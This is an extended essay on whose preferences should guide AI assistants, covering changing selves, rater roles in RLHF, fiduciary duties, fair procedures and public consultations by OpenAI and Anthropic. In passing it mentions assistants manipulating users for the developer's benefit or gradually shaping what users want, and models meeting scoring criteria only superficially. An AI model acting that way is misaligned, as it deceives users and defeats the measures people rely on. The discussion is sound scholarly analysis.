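The cases in Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, show why no simple rule will do.

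- **Erik** can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably not at ninety, which suggests that his later preferences should count.
- **Blandine** wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. Her old ambition seems to give her little reason to join a band.
- **Fernando** wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He knows that once he retires he will want his children to have it, and the commitment would be binding. Here the earlier preference seems to have a stronger claim.
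- **Cheragh** is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would be disappointed with the result. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Whatever she does, her later self will think it was the wrong choice.

Fernando's case resembles one from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit land, which he means to give to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and aims, which comes in degrees. The nobleman in middle age might be so weakly connected to the young man that it is almost as if a different person were asking. This makes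 the wife's promise easier to understand, but makes it less clear why the young man should have the power to bind his older self. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, raises a milder version of this problem.

L. A. Paul emphasises in *Transformative Experience* (2014) how little a person may know beforehand about an experience that will change her. Becoming a parent, for example, can change what she values, and she can't fully know in advance what it will be like. Her judgement afterwards isn't neutral either, because her values may have changed. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Pettigrew explains in an article about their argument, a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. Similarly, a user may be delighted with an assistant only because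 it has gradually made her want what it offers.

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group and takes a weighted average of their values. He credits Parfit's view of persons as part of the inspiration in LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*. Leaving out past selves, the calculation is

value of an option = w × its value to the present self + (1 − w) × its value to the future self it would lead to

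where w is the weight of the present self.

In one of his cases, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably change her values until it suited her very slightly better than conservation does today. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her and would leave her values unchanged, while police work is worth 4 by her present values and 7.2 by the values she would acquire. If her present and later values get equal weight, police work scores 5.6 and conservation 7. She should join the police only if her present values get less than about 6% of the weight.

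The calculation needs a common scale for the satisfactions of one person's different selves, which is as hard to justify as a common scale for different people. It also needs a weight for each self, and Aneri's preferences don't obviously determine those weights. The method shows what a choice depends on, but somebody still has to decide how much the present self should count. A company that sets the weights for its users is partly deciding who they will become.

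### Ground truth in typical feedback questions

The four positions agree about the dose of a medicine and diverge from there.

| Question for the rater | Tastes beyond error | Qualified judges | Idealised preferences | Realism about value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose correct? | A fact independent of the rater | The same | The same | The same |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Only facts about who likes which | A tone can be wrong for its purpose and audience, but some differences are blameless | What each user would want after trying both | Usually no further fact, except for realists about taste |
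| Is this joke offensive? | Only facts about who minds | Experienced judges who know the audience can correct hasty reactions | Whether people would still mind once they understood it | Possibly a further fact about whether it wrongs someone |
| Should I report my brother to the police? | Only facts about what people favour | A partial standard, since Hume thought vice a real fault even where custom approved of it | What the user would choose if informed and reflective | Possibly one correct answer, whatever anyone prefers |

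Many real questions combine several of these. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives the example of who won the 2020 US presidential election. That question has a factual answer, but the facts about the vote do not settle whether an AI system should state it or decline to discuss the subject. Moral advice usually also depends on ordinary facts, such as what the brother did and whether anyone is still in danger. Under all four views, raters can be wrong about those facts.

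The paper therefore recommends that developers split feedback into separate questions and collect the answers to each one differently. If raters are only asked to pick the better reply, and 25 of 41 prefer one answer about medicine, the developer can't tell whether they recognised the correct dose or liked the friendlier tone. With separate questions, the developer can ask a panel of pharmacists whether the dose is correct and survey a sample of users to find out how many like the tone.

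## Philosophical arguments on whose preferences should count

A developer can use a survey to find out how many users want the religious reply to the message about loss, but not to establish why users are the right people to ask or whether to do what most of them want. The assistant's advice also affects others. The mourner's brother has to attend the funeral that the assistant helps to plan, the public has to live with a technology that advises millions of people at once, and the company gets the blame if the advice is bad.

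In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Google researchers Gabriel and Keeling (2024) treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They assume that the system has no moral standing, so only the other three have claims. On their account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for example by manipulating users for the developer's benefit or restricting them too much for the sake of national security. But judging what is disproportionate requires first deciding how strong each party's claim is.

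### The user, other people, the public and the developer

The user has the most obvious claim to decide, because the grief is hers and she will read the reply. Gabriel and Keeling tentatively suggest that an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks, in the way she expects. This standard protects her from an assistant that overrides her wishes for her own good. But she may want something that harms another person, such as a eulogy that spreads a lie about her sister. Her wishes can also conflict, as when she wants to talk to the assistant all night but also to be rested for the funeral.

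People who never use the assistant therefore need some protection from those who do. Many writers on AI rely on John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". But nearly every reply affects someone other than the user. If assistants send mourners to counsellors, for example, a priest may lose parishioners, but that hardly entitles him to block that advice. The principle protects only important interests that people have a right to, so anyone applying it must first decide what those rights are.

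The public's claim is strongest where AI affects the institutions everyone depends on. Gabriel argues that AI systems in such settings must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. A court that uses AI, for example, owes the public such a justification. The public's claim to decide how an assistant comforts a widow seems weaker, and a majority vote could impose the majority's faith on her.

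The developer can argue that its preferences should count because it built and owns the system. Its reputation depends on what the system writes, and it may even have an interest in free speech. It also has to answer for any harm the system causes, and people who are responsible for something usually expect some control over it. But the developer profits from its decisions, and users can't see how it makes them.

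Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this control creates duties. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has to put another person's interests first when managing that person's affairs. Developers can change an assistant's personality or memory at any time, and users who rely on it for months can't check whether those changes serve them. An assistant built for advice or companionship also presents itself as acting for the user, which Lange treats as an implied promise by its developer. He derives four duties from it:

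- *Loyalty* means not putting the developer's interests above the user's.
- *Care* includes finding out about harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice.
- *Good faith* means changing the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect of it.
- *Candour* means telling users about important changes.

A trustee who invests a trust's money in her own business is disloyal even if the investment succeeds. Similarly, Lange thinks a developer that adjusts replies to keep users engaged has a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed. The developer should remove the conflict or keep it from influencing the assistant's design, and if it can do neither, it should stop the activity. A loyal developer may still make a profit and learn from signals that really track users' benefit.

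Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries argued that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that courts could not enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Partly for these reasons, Lange limits his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods. He leaves open what a developer should do when it can't serve all its users. The duty of loyalty forbids choosing the religious reply because it keeps people online longer, but it doesn't determine whether the devout or the secular users should get the reply they want.

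### Three roles for feedback providers

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater could be meant to play when she picks one of two replies: extension, evidence and authority.

A rater can have three roles, which call for different procedures. In the *extension* role, she stands in for the company's designers, who don't have time to judge every reply. She should pick the reply they would have picked, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. In the *evidence* role, her choice helps the developer learn about a fact or about what people prefer. In the *authority* role, her choice counts because she belongs to a group that represents the population. The designers then have a reason to follow the group's decision even if they think it is wrong, much as a losing candidate accepts an election result.

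| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Yes, above all agreement with the designers | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Is this dose correct, given what you know? | Often | A majority is usually enough |
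| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know what others prefer | Would most people welcome this reply? | No, because people's preferences really differ | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be allowed to reply like this? | No | By whatever rule is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

OpenAI mostly used the extension role for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they set 75% agreement with their own judgments as a rough minimum for applicants for the rating work. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that they wanted knowledge they lacked. Coyne considers mixing roles like this a minor flaw in many projects. Vagueness is a more common flaw. A rater who must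 ensure that replies are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, her own judgment or her community's standards. Raters may therefore sometimes disagree because they understand the job differently.

Extension and authority contradict each other, because a group can't decide independently if the company selects its members for agreeing with it. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because twelve attentive people are likely to be right and partly because they were chosen at random.

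Coyne would choose the role according to the question. He would leave tone to the company, since no answer is correct, the company owns the system, and outsiders have no say in how it words its replies. For a political controversy, such as whether an assistant should say who won a disputed election, he recommends the authority role because the decision affects the whole community. The message about loss fits neither case well. Mentioning God looks like a choice of style to someone without religious beliefs, but a devout user may see it as a matter of values. The argument from ownership also depends on users being able to switch easily if they dislike a company's choice.

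### Whether paid raters can represent the public

If the people recruited to judge an AI system's behavior have authority over how it should behave, there is an argument for recruiting a representative group even when doing so doesn't help the developer predict what users want. Citizens would object to an election that skipped their region even if their votes could not have changed the result. People may likewise want a say in how a powerful AI system behaves, through a group that includes people like them.

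Coyne accepts that a single rater has no such authority. He thinks a group could acquire it if its members were chosen by a random or representative procedure and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. Some philosophers defend choosing legislators by lot on similar grounds.

InstructGPT's contractors did not meet either condition, and OpenAI didn't claim that they represented the public. A company could try to do better, but its raters would still be accountable to it. Coyne replies that an organisation can create roles with authority over it, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This answers the objection that raters are paid, since legislators and jurors are paid too. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the company can dismiss or overrule them, because an agency's independence usually rests on a law. A company can quietly withdraw a promise to stay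 out of its raters' decisions, and if it keeps the right to discard judgments it dislikes, the raters are only advisers.

The company can also influence the result without overruling anyone, because under Borda count, adding a reply to the comparison can change which of the others wins. Even if the raters are perfectly representative, whoever chooses the prompts, the replies and the rule for combining judgments has a good deal of power over what the group appears to want.

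Majority rule can also be hard to justify to people who always lose, even in a properly independent group. People have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others, but the members of a small faith may lose every vote on how assistants talk about God. A developer could give them extra influence, but would then have to explain why this minority deserves it and another doesn't.

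Raters may have too little independence, but they may also have too much freedom. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare them with judges who apply abstract principles to difficult cases. When two principles conflict, such as giving a patient full information and reducing the patient's anxiety, the rater decides which matters more, and hardly anyone reviews that decision. The researchers warn that this can create a false impression of ethical compliance. Coyne has a related worry, which he calls "responsibility laundering": a company might say that experts or the public had decided how its system behaves while it kept most of the control itself. In the extension role, it is at least clear who is responsible.

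### Fair principles for people who disagree

A representative group would still have to decide what an AI system should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six options: a person's instructions, intentions, observed choices, informed preferences, interests or values. The first five need additional limits, because people can intend harm, well-informed people can still have cruel preferences, and stealing may be in a thief's interest. Gabriel therefore wants AI systems to follow moral principles, but people disagree about those too.

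Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles instead of looking for the one true moral theory. Even if developers found the true theory, they could not convince every reasonable person of it by argument, so building it into AI would impose it on those who still disagreed. He borrows this reasoning from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles free and equal people could agree on while keeping their different beliefs about how to live.

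Gabriel discusses three procedures for choosing the principles AI should follow. People could look for principles they already share, though perhaps for different reasons. They could combine their views by voting or by adding up preferences, though social choice theorists have described difficulties with this. Or they could choose principles from behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, as if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and to remain under some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

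*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested part of this idea. People who didn't know which position they would occupy were more likely than those who did to choose principles that favoured the worst-off. They were also more likely to endorse those principles on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

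Experimenters can hide participants' positions from them but can't make them forget their religion, which is what divides people over the message about loss. Still, a person can ask which assistant she would want if she didn't know whether she would be among the 55% who prefer the religious reply or the 45% who prefer the secular one. She would probably choose an assistant that tries to find out what each mourner wants over one that gives everyone the majority's reply.

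Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise the influential formula that AI systems should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that it gives too little guidance when several people are involved, and that it doesn't justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. In examples from their earlier chapter, an honest answer to one person may reveal another's secret, and helping a user get a scarce opportunity may take it from somebody else. Adding up benefits and harms may be the wrong way to settle such cases if one of the people has a right to privacy. Gabriel and Keeling would resolve these conflicts with principles that come from a fair process and could vary between settings.

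*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* raises a problem for any procedure that gives everyone an equal say. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A widow seems to have a much stronger claim than a stranger over the wording of a message addressed to her, so it would be unfair to give them one vote each. However, people may disagree about how strong the claims are.

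People may also disagree about which procedure is fair. The veil of ignorance tends to favour the worst-off, whereas a vote tends to favour the majority, so the choice of procedure partly determines the outcome. Gabriel's approach still improves on a private decision by the developer, because it requires the developer to offer reasons that people with other beliefs could accept.

### Norms for a good assistant

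Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. Preferences depend on people's reasons and values. They can be incomplete, change over time or reflect social pressure, so a developer needs another standard for choosing which ones an assistant should act on. The paper proposes norms suited to the system's role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

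They argue that RLHF already works in this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. A contractor comparing two condolence messages is usually judging which is the better reply, not saying which she would want if her own husband died. Similarly, a dog-show judge can pick the best poodle while preferring terriers.

On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand her options without pretending to know which is best. It puts her values ahead of a passing request, lets them change without manipulating her, and refuses to help her harm others. This ideal gives the developer more guidance on the message about loss than a 73% win rate does. An assistant that knows nothing about the sender should not assume she is or isn't religious, and it can ask.

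Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when many people are involved, they should negotiate standards instead of having a system add up their preferences. For example, even if most users said they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, that wouldn't show that developers should build one. Copyright holders would still have a legitimate claim, however much users enjoyed the stories, and a fair standard might give those holders a veto.

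People also disagree about what makes a good assistant. A chaplain and a secular counsellor may both be excellent at helping mourners and still train an assistant differently. A developer that wants to teach a model the norms of assistance therefore still has to decide whose judgments to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society has to settle these norms collectively, and that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences to help her.

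The researchers give several replies to the worry that people will never agree. An AI system could follow norms that people would agree on if they negotiated. If a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. If it could seriously harm others, the researchers hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They also think it is easier to agree on a few standards than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

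Giving different users separate systems works well for condolence messages, since a secular mourner loses nothing when a devout one receives a prayer. But it doesn't resolve what an assistant should do when its user wants to deceive someone else. Relying on what people would hypothetically agree to is less reassuring, because somebody has to predict that agreement, and a company may predict whatever suits its interests.

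### Preferences that a developer may discount

All of these approaches let a developer give some preferences less weight, or none. Malicious preferences are the clearest case. If a user wants help humiliating his sister at their father's funeral, the strength of his wish doesn't count in its favour.

Some preferences can restrict other people without being malicious. A devout man may sincerely want AI assistants to send him religious condolences and to stop sending anyone secular ones. If the developer counts both wishes, the man gets a say over how strangers mourn. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people, such as opinions about their sexuality, can limit those people's freedom. The developer can ignore the man's wish about other people's messages and still give him the religious messages he wants.

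Preferences based on false beliefs are easier to deal with, at least when the assistant can correct the belief and let the user choose again. But correcting false beliefs removes only some harmful preferences. Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view, a fully informed and rational person can still want to hurt herself or others.

The hardest cases are *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to what is available to them. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people from more fortunate backgrounds. Suppose a widow who has always put her relatives first asks an AI assistant only how to feed the funeral guests. She may want nothing for herself because she has learned not to expect it. An assistant that gives her exactly what she asks for would then help keep her expectations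 low.

But letting a developer act on that suspicion would be risky. A secular company could dismiss a devout woman's contentment as the product of her upbringing, and she could say the same about its employees. Upbringing influences nearly everyone's preferences, so the developer would need a test for which influences are oppressive, and no such test is generally accepted. The assistant could instead help the widow with the food and mention a bereavement payment she may be able to claim, which gives her another option without overruling her.

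### Human rights and the power to set limits

Developers who refuse some requests need a basis for refusal that people with different beliefs could accept. Gabriel thinks human rights could serve this purpose well. Treaties already protect people from violence and recognise a right to goods such as food and education. Defenders of human rights have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People can accept these rights without agreeing on a moral theory, since one person may believe human life is sacred and another may believe the rights promote welfare.

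Gabriel also sees gaps in human rights as a guide for AI. People widely accept rights *not* to suffer certain harms, but those rights give little guidance about what an AI system should do in most situations. Rights *to* goods and services would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and it isn't obvious what they require of a company's chatbot. They would probably forbid an assistant to bully a mourner into giving up her religion, but they don't determine which of two kind replies it should give. Even a developer that fully respects human rights has to decide whether the assistant will mention God.

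Published ethical codes for AI are another possible basis for agreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But interpretations of these principles varied, companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

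Such vagueness leaves a lot of power to whoever interprets the principles. If a developer counts only physical injury as harm, its assistant may help a user torment his family. If it counts any distress to a relative, the assistant may refuse to help a widow plan the secular funeral she wants because her mother-in-law would be upset. Both developers could say that users are free within limits set by society. Gabriel and Keeling observe that developers often choose the principles they use in training privately, drawing on a mixture of company policy, law and human rights documents. They expect people to keep asking who gave developers the right to decide.

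Some developers have tried asking the public to set the limits. But somebody still has to choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, which again raises the question of whose values should guide those choices. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to make morally controversial outputs legitimate where reasonable people disagree. They suggest paying less attention to who takes part in training and more to whether the people affected can hold AI to account.

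Schuster and Kilov take unelected decision-makers as their model. Nobody votes for public health officers or car designers, yet people mostly accept their decisions about safety. Schuster and Kilov attribute this to indirect oversight by democratic institutions and to the decision-makers' ability to give reasons that others can challenge. An AI developer could meet a similar standard if it published its rules and the reasons for them, let people contest particular decisions, and answered to a regulator that voters could influence. This would work best for decisions that do visible damage, such as refusing someone a loan. A widow who wanted a prayer but received only practical advice is unlikely to complain, and may never find out that the assistant could have answered differently.

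## Reports from developers who asked the public

People can challenge a developer's rules only if the developer publishes them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution for Claude. Written rules also give the public a way to influence a model besides rating its replies. A rater who picks the secular reply to the message about loss adds one comparison to the training data, whereas a rule against mentioning God unless the user has could affect the reply to every such message. Both companies have asked the public what the rules should be, and most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies' own reports.

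### The current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new structure based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Under the Spec, some rules bind everyone, such as the rule against helping a user make a bomb. The rest are defaults, which apply until someone changes them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user has to ask explicitly if she wants the model to depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but the model can adapt its tone and style in response to hints. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version adds a section on how a model should use earlier conversations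 and memories to understand what people want. A mourner who has told the assistant about her church might therefore get a religious reply without asking for one.

The Spec also lets a model mention what a user might want on reflection, but the model should act on what she actually chooses. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

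Anthropic published its current approach in *Claude's new constitution* on 22 January 2026. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people, but Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude. The constitution is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A character-based approach leaves more to the model's judgment when it has to work out what would comfort a particular mourner.

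OpenAI's employees write most of the rules for its models. Any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI lists public feedback as one source of revisions. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values that people disagree about. Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing to its constitution.

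### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic tested what would happen if the public wrote the constitution. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that looks for ways to give society a say in AI development. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

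A survey company recruited the participants, aiming for a representative sample of adults by age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the previous month and read news about it in the previous four months. In pilots without this requirement, people were confused and wrote statements unrelated to AI. The requirement made the answers more useful, but it excluded people who pay little attention to AI, even though AI may affect them too.

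Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. CIP removed statements that were hateful, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Even if all the votes had been on those 275, each statement would have averaged only about 139. For an evenly split statement, a random sample of 139 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a sample of 1,000.

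Polis identified two groups of people who tended to vote differently. The organisers kept only statements with enough support in both. They dropped a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. "AI should be an ordained minister" failed because few people in either group wanted it. A rule about offering prayers to the bereaved would have needed both groups' support. If the groups had disagreed, the constitution would have contained no such rule, and the developer would have had to settle the matter some other way.

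The organisers also merged similar statements, partly to keep the text about as long as Anthropic's own, which had 58 principles. An idea that many people had suggested therefore carried no extra weight, and the organisers were unsure whether this was right. They then reworded the statements in the form that Constitutional AI uses to compare two replies, such as "Choose the response that is more X".

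About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's prohibited bad behaviour.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social characteristics tested, especially disability and physical appearance.

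However, its answers to opinion polls were generally a little less like the American public's than the other model's were, and both models answered more like liberals than like conservatives. The public could still have had a real influence. People can agree that a chatbot should be balanced and accessible without wanting it to share their opinions, and a rule about balance would not make a model answer a poll as the average American does.

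The comparison may understate the effect of the public's principles. Both models were trained on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. A principle about disability can't change a model much if hardly any of the prompts involve disability. Anthropic thinks using the same prompts was probably a mistake.

Technical decisions also affected the outcome. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful earlier responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. This change made the models usable instead of irritating, although participants had not voted on the weighting.

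*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the exercise, starts from a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only people who decide how models behave. The organisers still decided whom to ask, which statements to remove and how to word the rest. They disclosed these decisions in unusual detail, but Anthropic didn't promise in its report to use the public's text in its products.

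### OpenAI's survey about the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey about a rulebook that the company was already using. The survey covered about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the best reply might be subjective. For each prompt, the participant ranked four replies and explained the ranking, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models, rank the same replies according to the Spec.

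People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% does not necessarily measure support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had trained on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked the replies as people would for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec. The average also doesn't show who disagreed. It could be 80% if everyone objected to one ranking in five, or if a fifth of the participants objected to nearly all of them, which would be a much more serious problem.

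OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But the automated method can handle far more responses, so it becomes more attractive as the number of participants grows.

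OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It distinguished clarifications of existing principles from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals, deferred some, and rejected others because they conflicted with its principles or were impractical. The more authority a rule had in the Spec, the less likely OpenAI was to change it.

OpenAI explained its caution most clearly for political persuasion and erotica. A participant judging one persuasive political message might not consider what could happen if a company produced such messages for millions of voters. Someone judging an erotic reply might not think about children's safety or users becoming emotionally dependent on the assistant.

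These are good reasons not to treat a ranking as a vote on policy. But a company could use similar reasons to dismiss almost any result it disliked, because participants who judge single replies can never see all the consequences. OpenAI could have told the participants about the risks and asked them again. It accepts that it needs methods that give people more context and time to deliberate.

OpenAI reviewed the final decisions internally, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. It did not ask the participants whether they approved of the resulting rules.

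### Reasons as scoring criteria

*CoVal*, a report from OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), describes how the same survey also collected people's reasons in a form that a computer could use. After ranking the replies to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria that a reply might meet, such as presenting both sides of an argument. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Other participants did not see these additions, so only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it.

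AI classifiers removed unclear or irrelevant criteria, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues published them in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. The core version has at most four per prompt, all popular and compatible with one another.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full version included a criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also criteria to give Islamic context and discuss the drawbacks for women. The core version included criteria for a neutral tone and some mention of gender equality, but left out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

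The full version preserves disagreement in the data, but a single score can still conceal it. Each criterion that a reply meets adds to its score according to

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is then divided by the highest score that any reply could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but 16 raters give a criterion only twice the weight of one rater. Here is how three invented criteria for the message about loss would count:

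| Criterion | Ratings | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be warm | 16 people give 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Offer a prayer | 9 people give 8, and 7 people give −8 | 1 | 2 |
| Mention that healing takes time | Its author gives 8 | 8 | 8 |

A warm reply with a prayer scores 14 out of 22, or 0.64. A warm reply that mentions time scores 20 out of 22, or 0.91, although most of the 16 people strongly wanted the prayer. Strong feelings for and against the prayer nearly cancel out, so one person's suggestion to mention time counts four times as much as the prayer. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim their formula is the best one. Because they published the individual ratings, other researchers can calculate separate scores for people who want a prayer and people who don't.

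To test the scores, they asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey, to rank replies to 140 of the prompts. Each person ranked three replies to a prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

Participants preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result was similar for new participants, so the criteria did not only reflect the tastes of the people who supplied them. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. Some difference between the two figures is unavoidable when people disagree. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, a score that always favoured the majority's choice would still match only 65% of individual choices.

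The scores matched the combined ranking on fewer pairs of the original replies, about 60%. The sets of replies differed too much to compare directly, but the lower figure is a reason not to assume that 75% would hold for other kinds of replies. When two replies had similar scores, predictions were only slightly better than chance.

Another example shows how the participants' criteria can conflict with the user's wishes. A parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but did not say what those beliefs were. One core criterion was that the reply should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would welcome that, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs might have wanted help explaining those beliefs kindly. A high score here measures how well the reply matches the participants' views, which may differ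 from the parent's.

CoVal makes this kind of conflict easier to find than a ranking would, because a critic can point to the criterion, remove it and see whether another reply then scores higher. Hitzig and colleagues present it mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and do not report using it to change the Model Spec. They warn that training a model to maximise the score might produce replies that meet every criterion only superficially.

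### Users, study participants and the wider public

The three reports use the opinions of about 2,000 people in total, because OpenAI's two reports draw mostly on the same group. Asking more people would not settle whether these were the right people to ask. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes three groups that developers might mean by "the public": users, people who take part in studies and polls, and anyone who chooses to report a problem.

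A developer's users and the general public can want different things. A speaker at a workshop that Dai organised showed poll results in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that consults only its users will probably hear less from people who object to its product and so avoid it.

For its largest consultation in 2026, Anthropic invited people who use Claude to explain how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 accepted. They lived in 159 countries, and many wanted more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The answers reveal much about what users want, but despite their number they may not be representative even of Claude's users, because people chose whether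 to respond. Anthropic also did not ask which rules Claude should follow. It states that it uses findings from this kind of research to change Claude's behaviour.

Recruiting people for a study gives researchers more control over who takes part, but it creates other problems. Dai reports that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that workshop participants could not determine how this affects who volunteers. She still thinks polls can show the broad direction of public opinion if nobody takes the exact figures too seriously. A poll read this way could show that most people want honest answers, but not whether 45% or 55% want a religious reply to the message about loss.

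Polls about AI itself support her caution. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each of which worded the question differently. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, so the size of the majority is uncertain.

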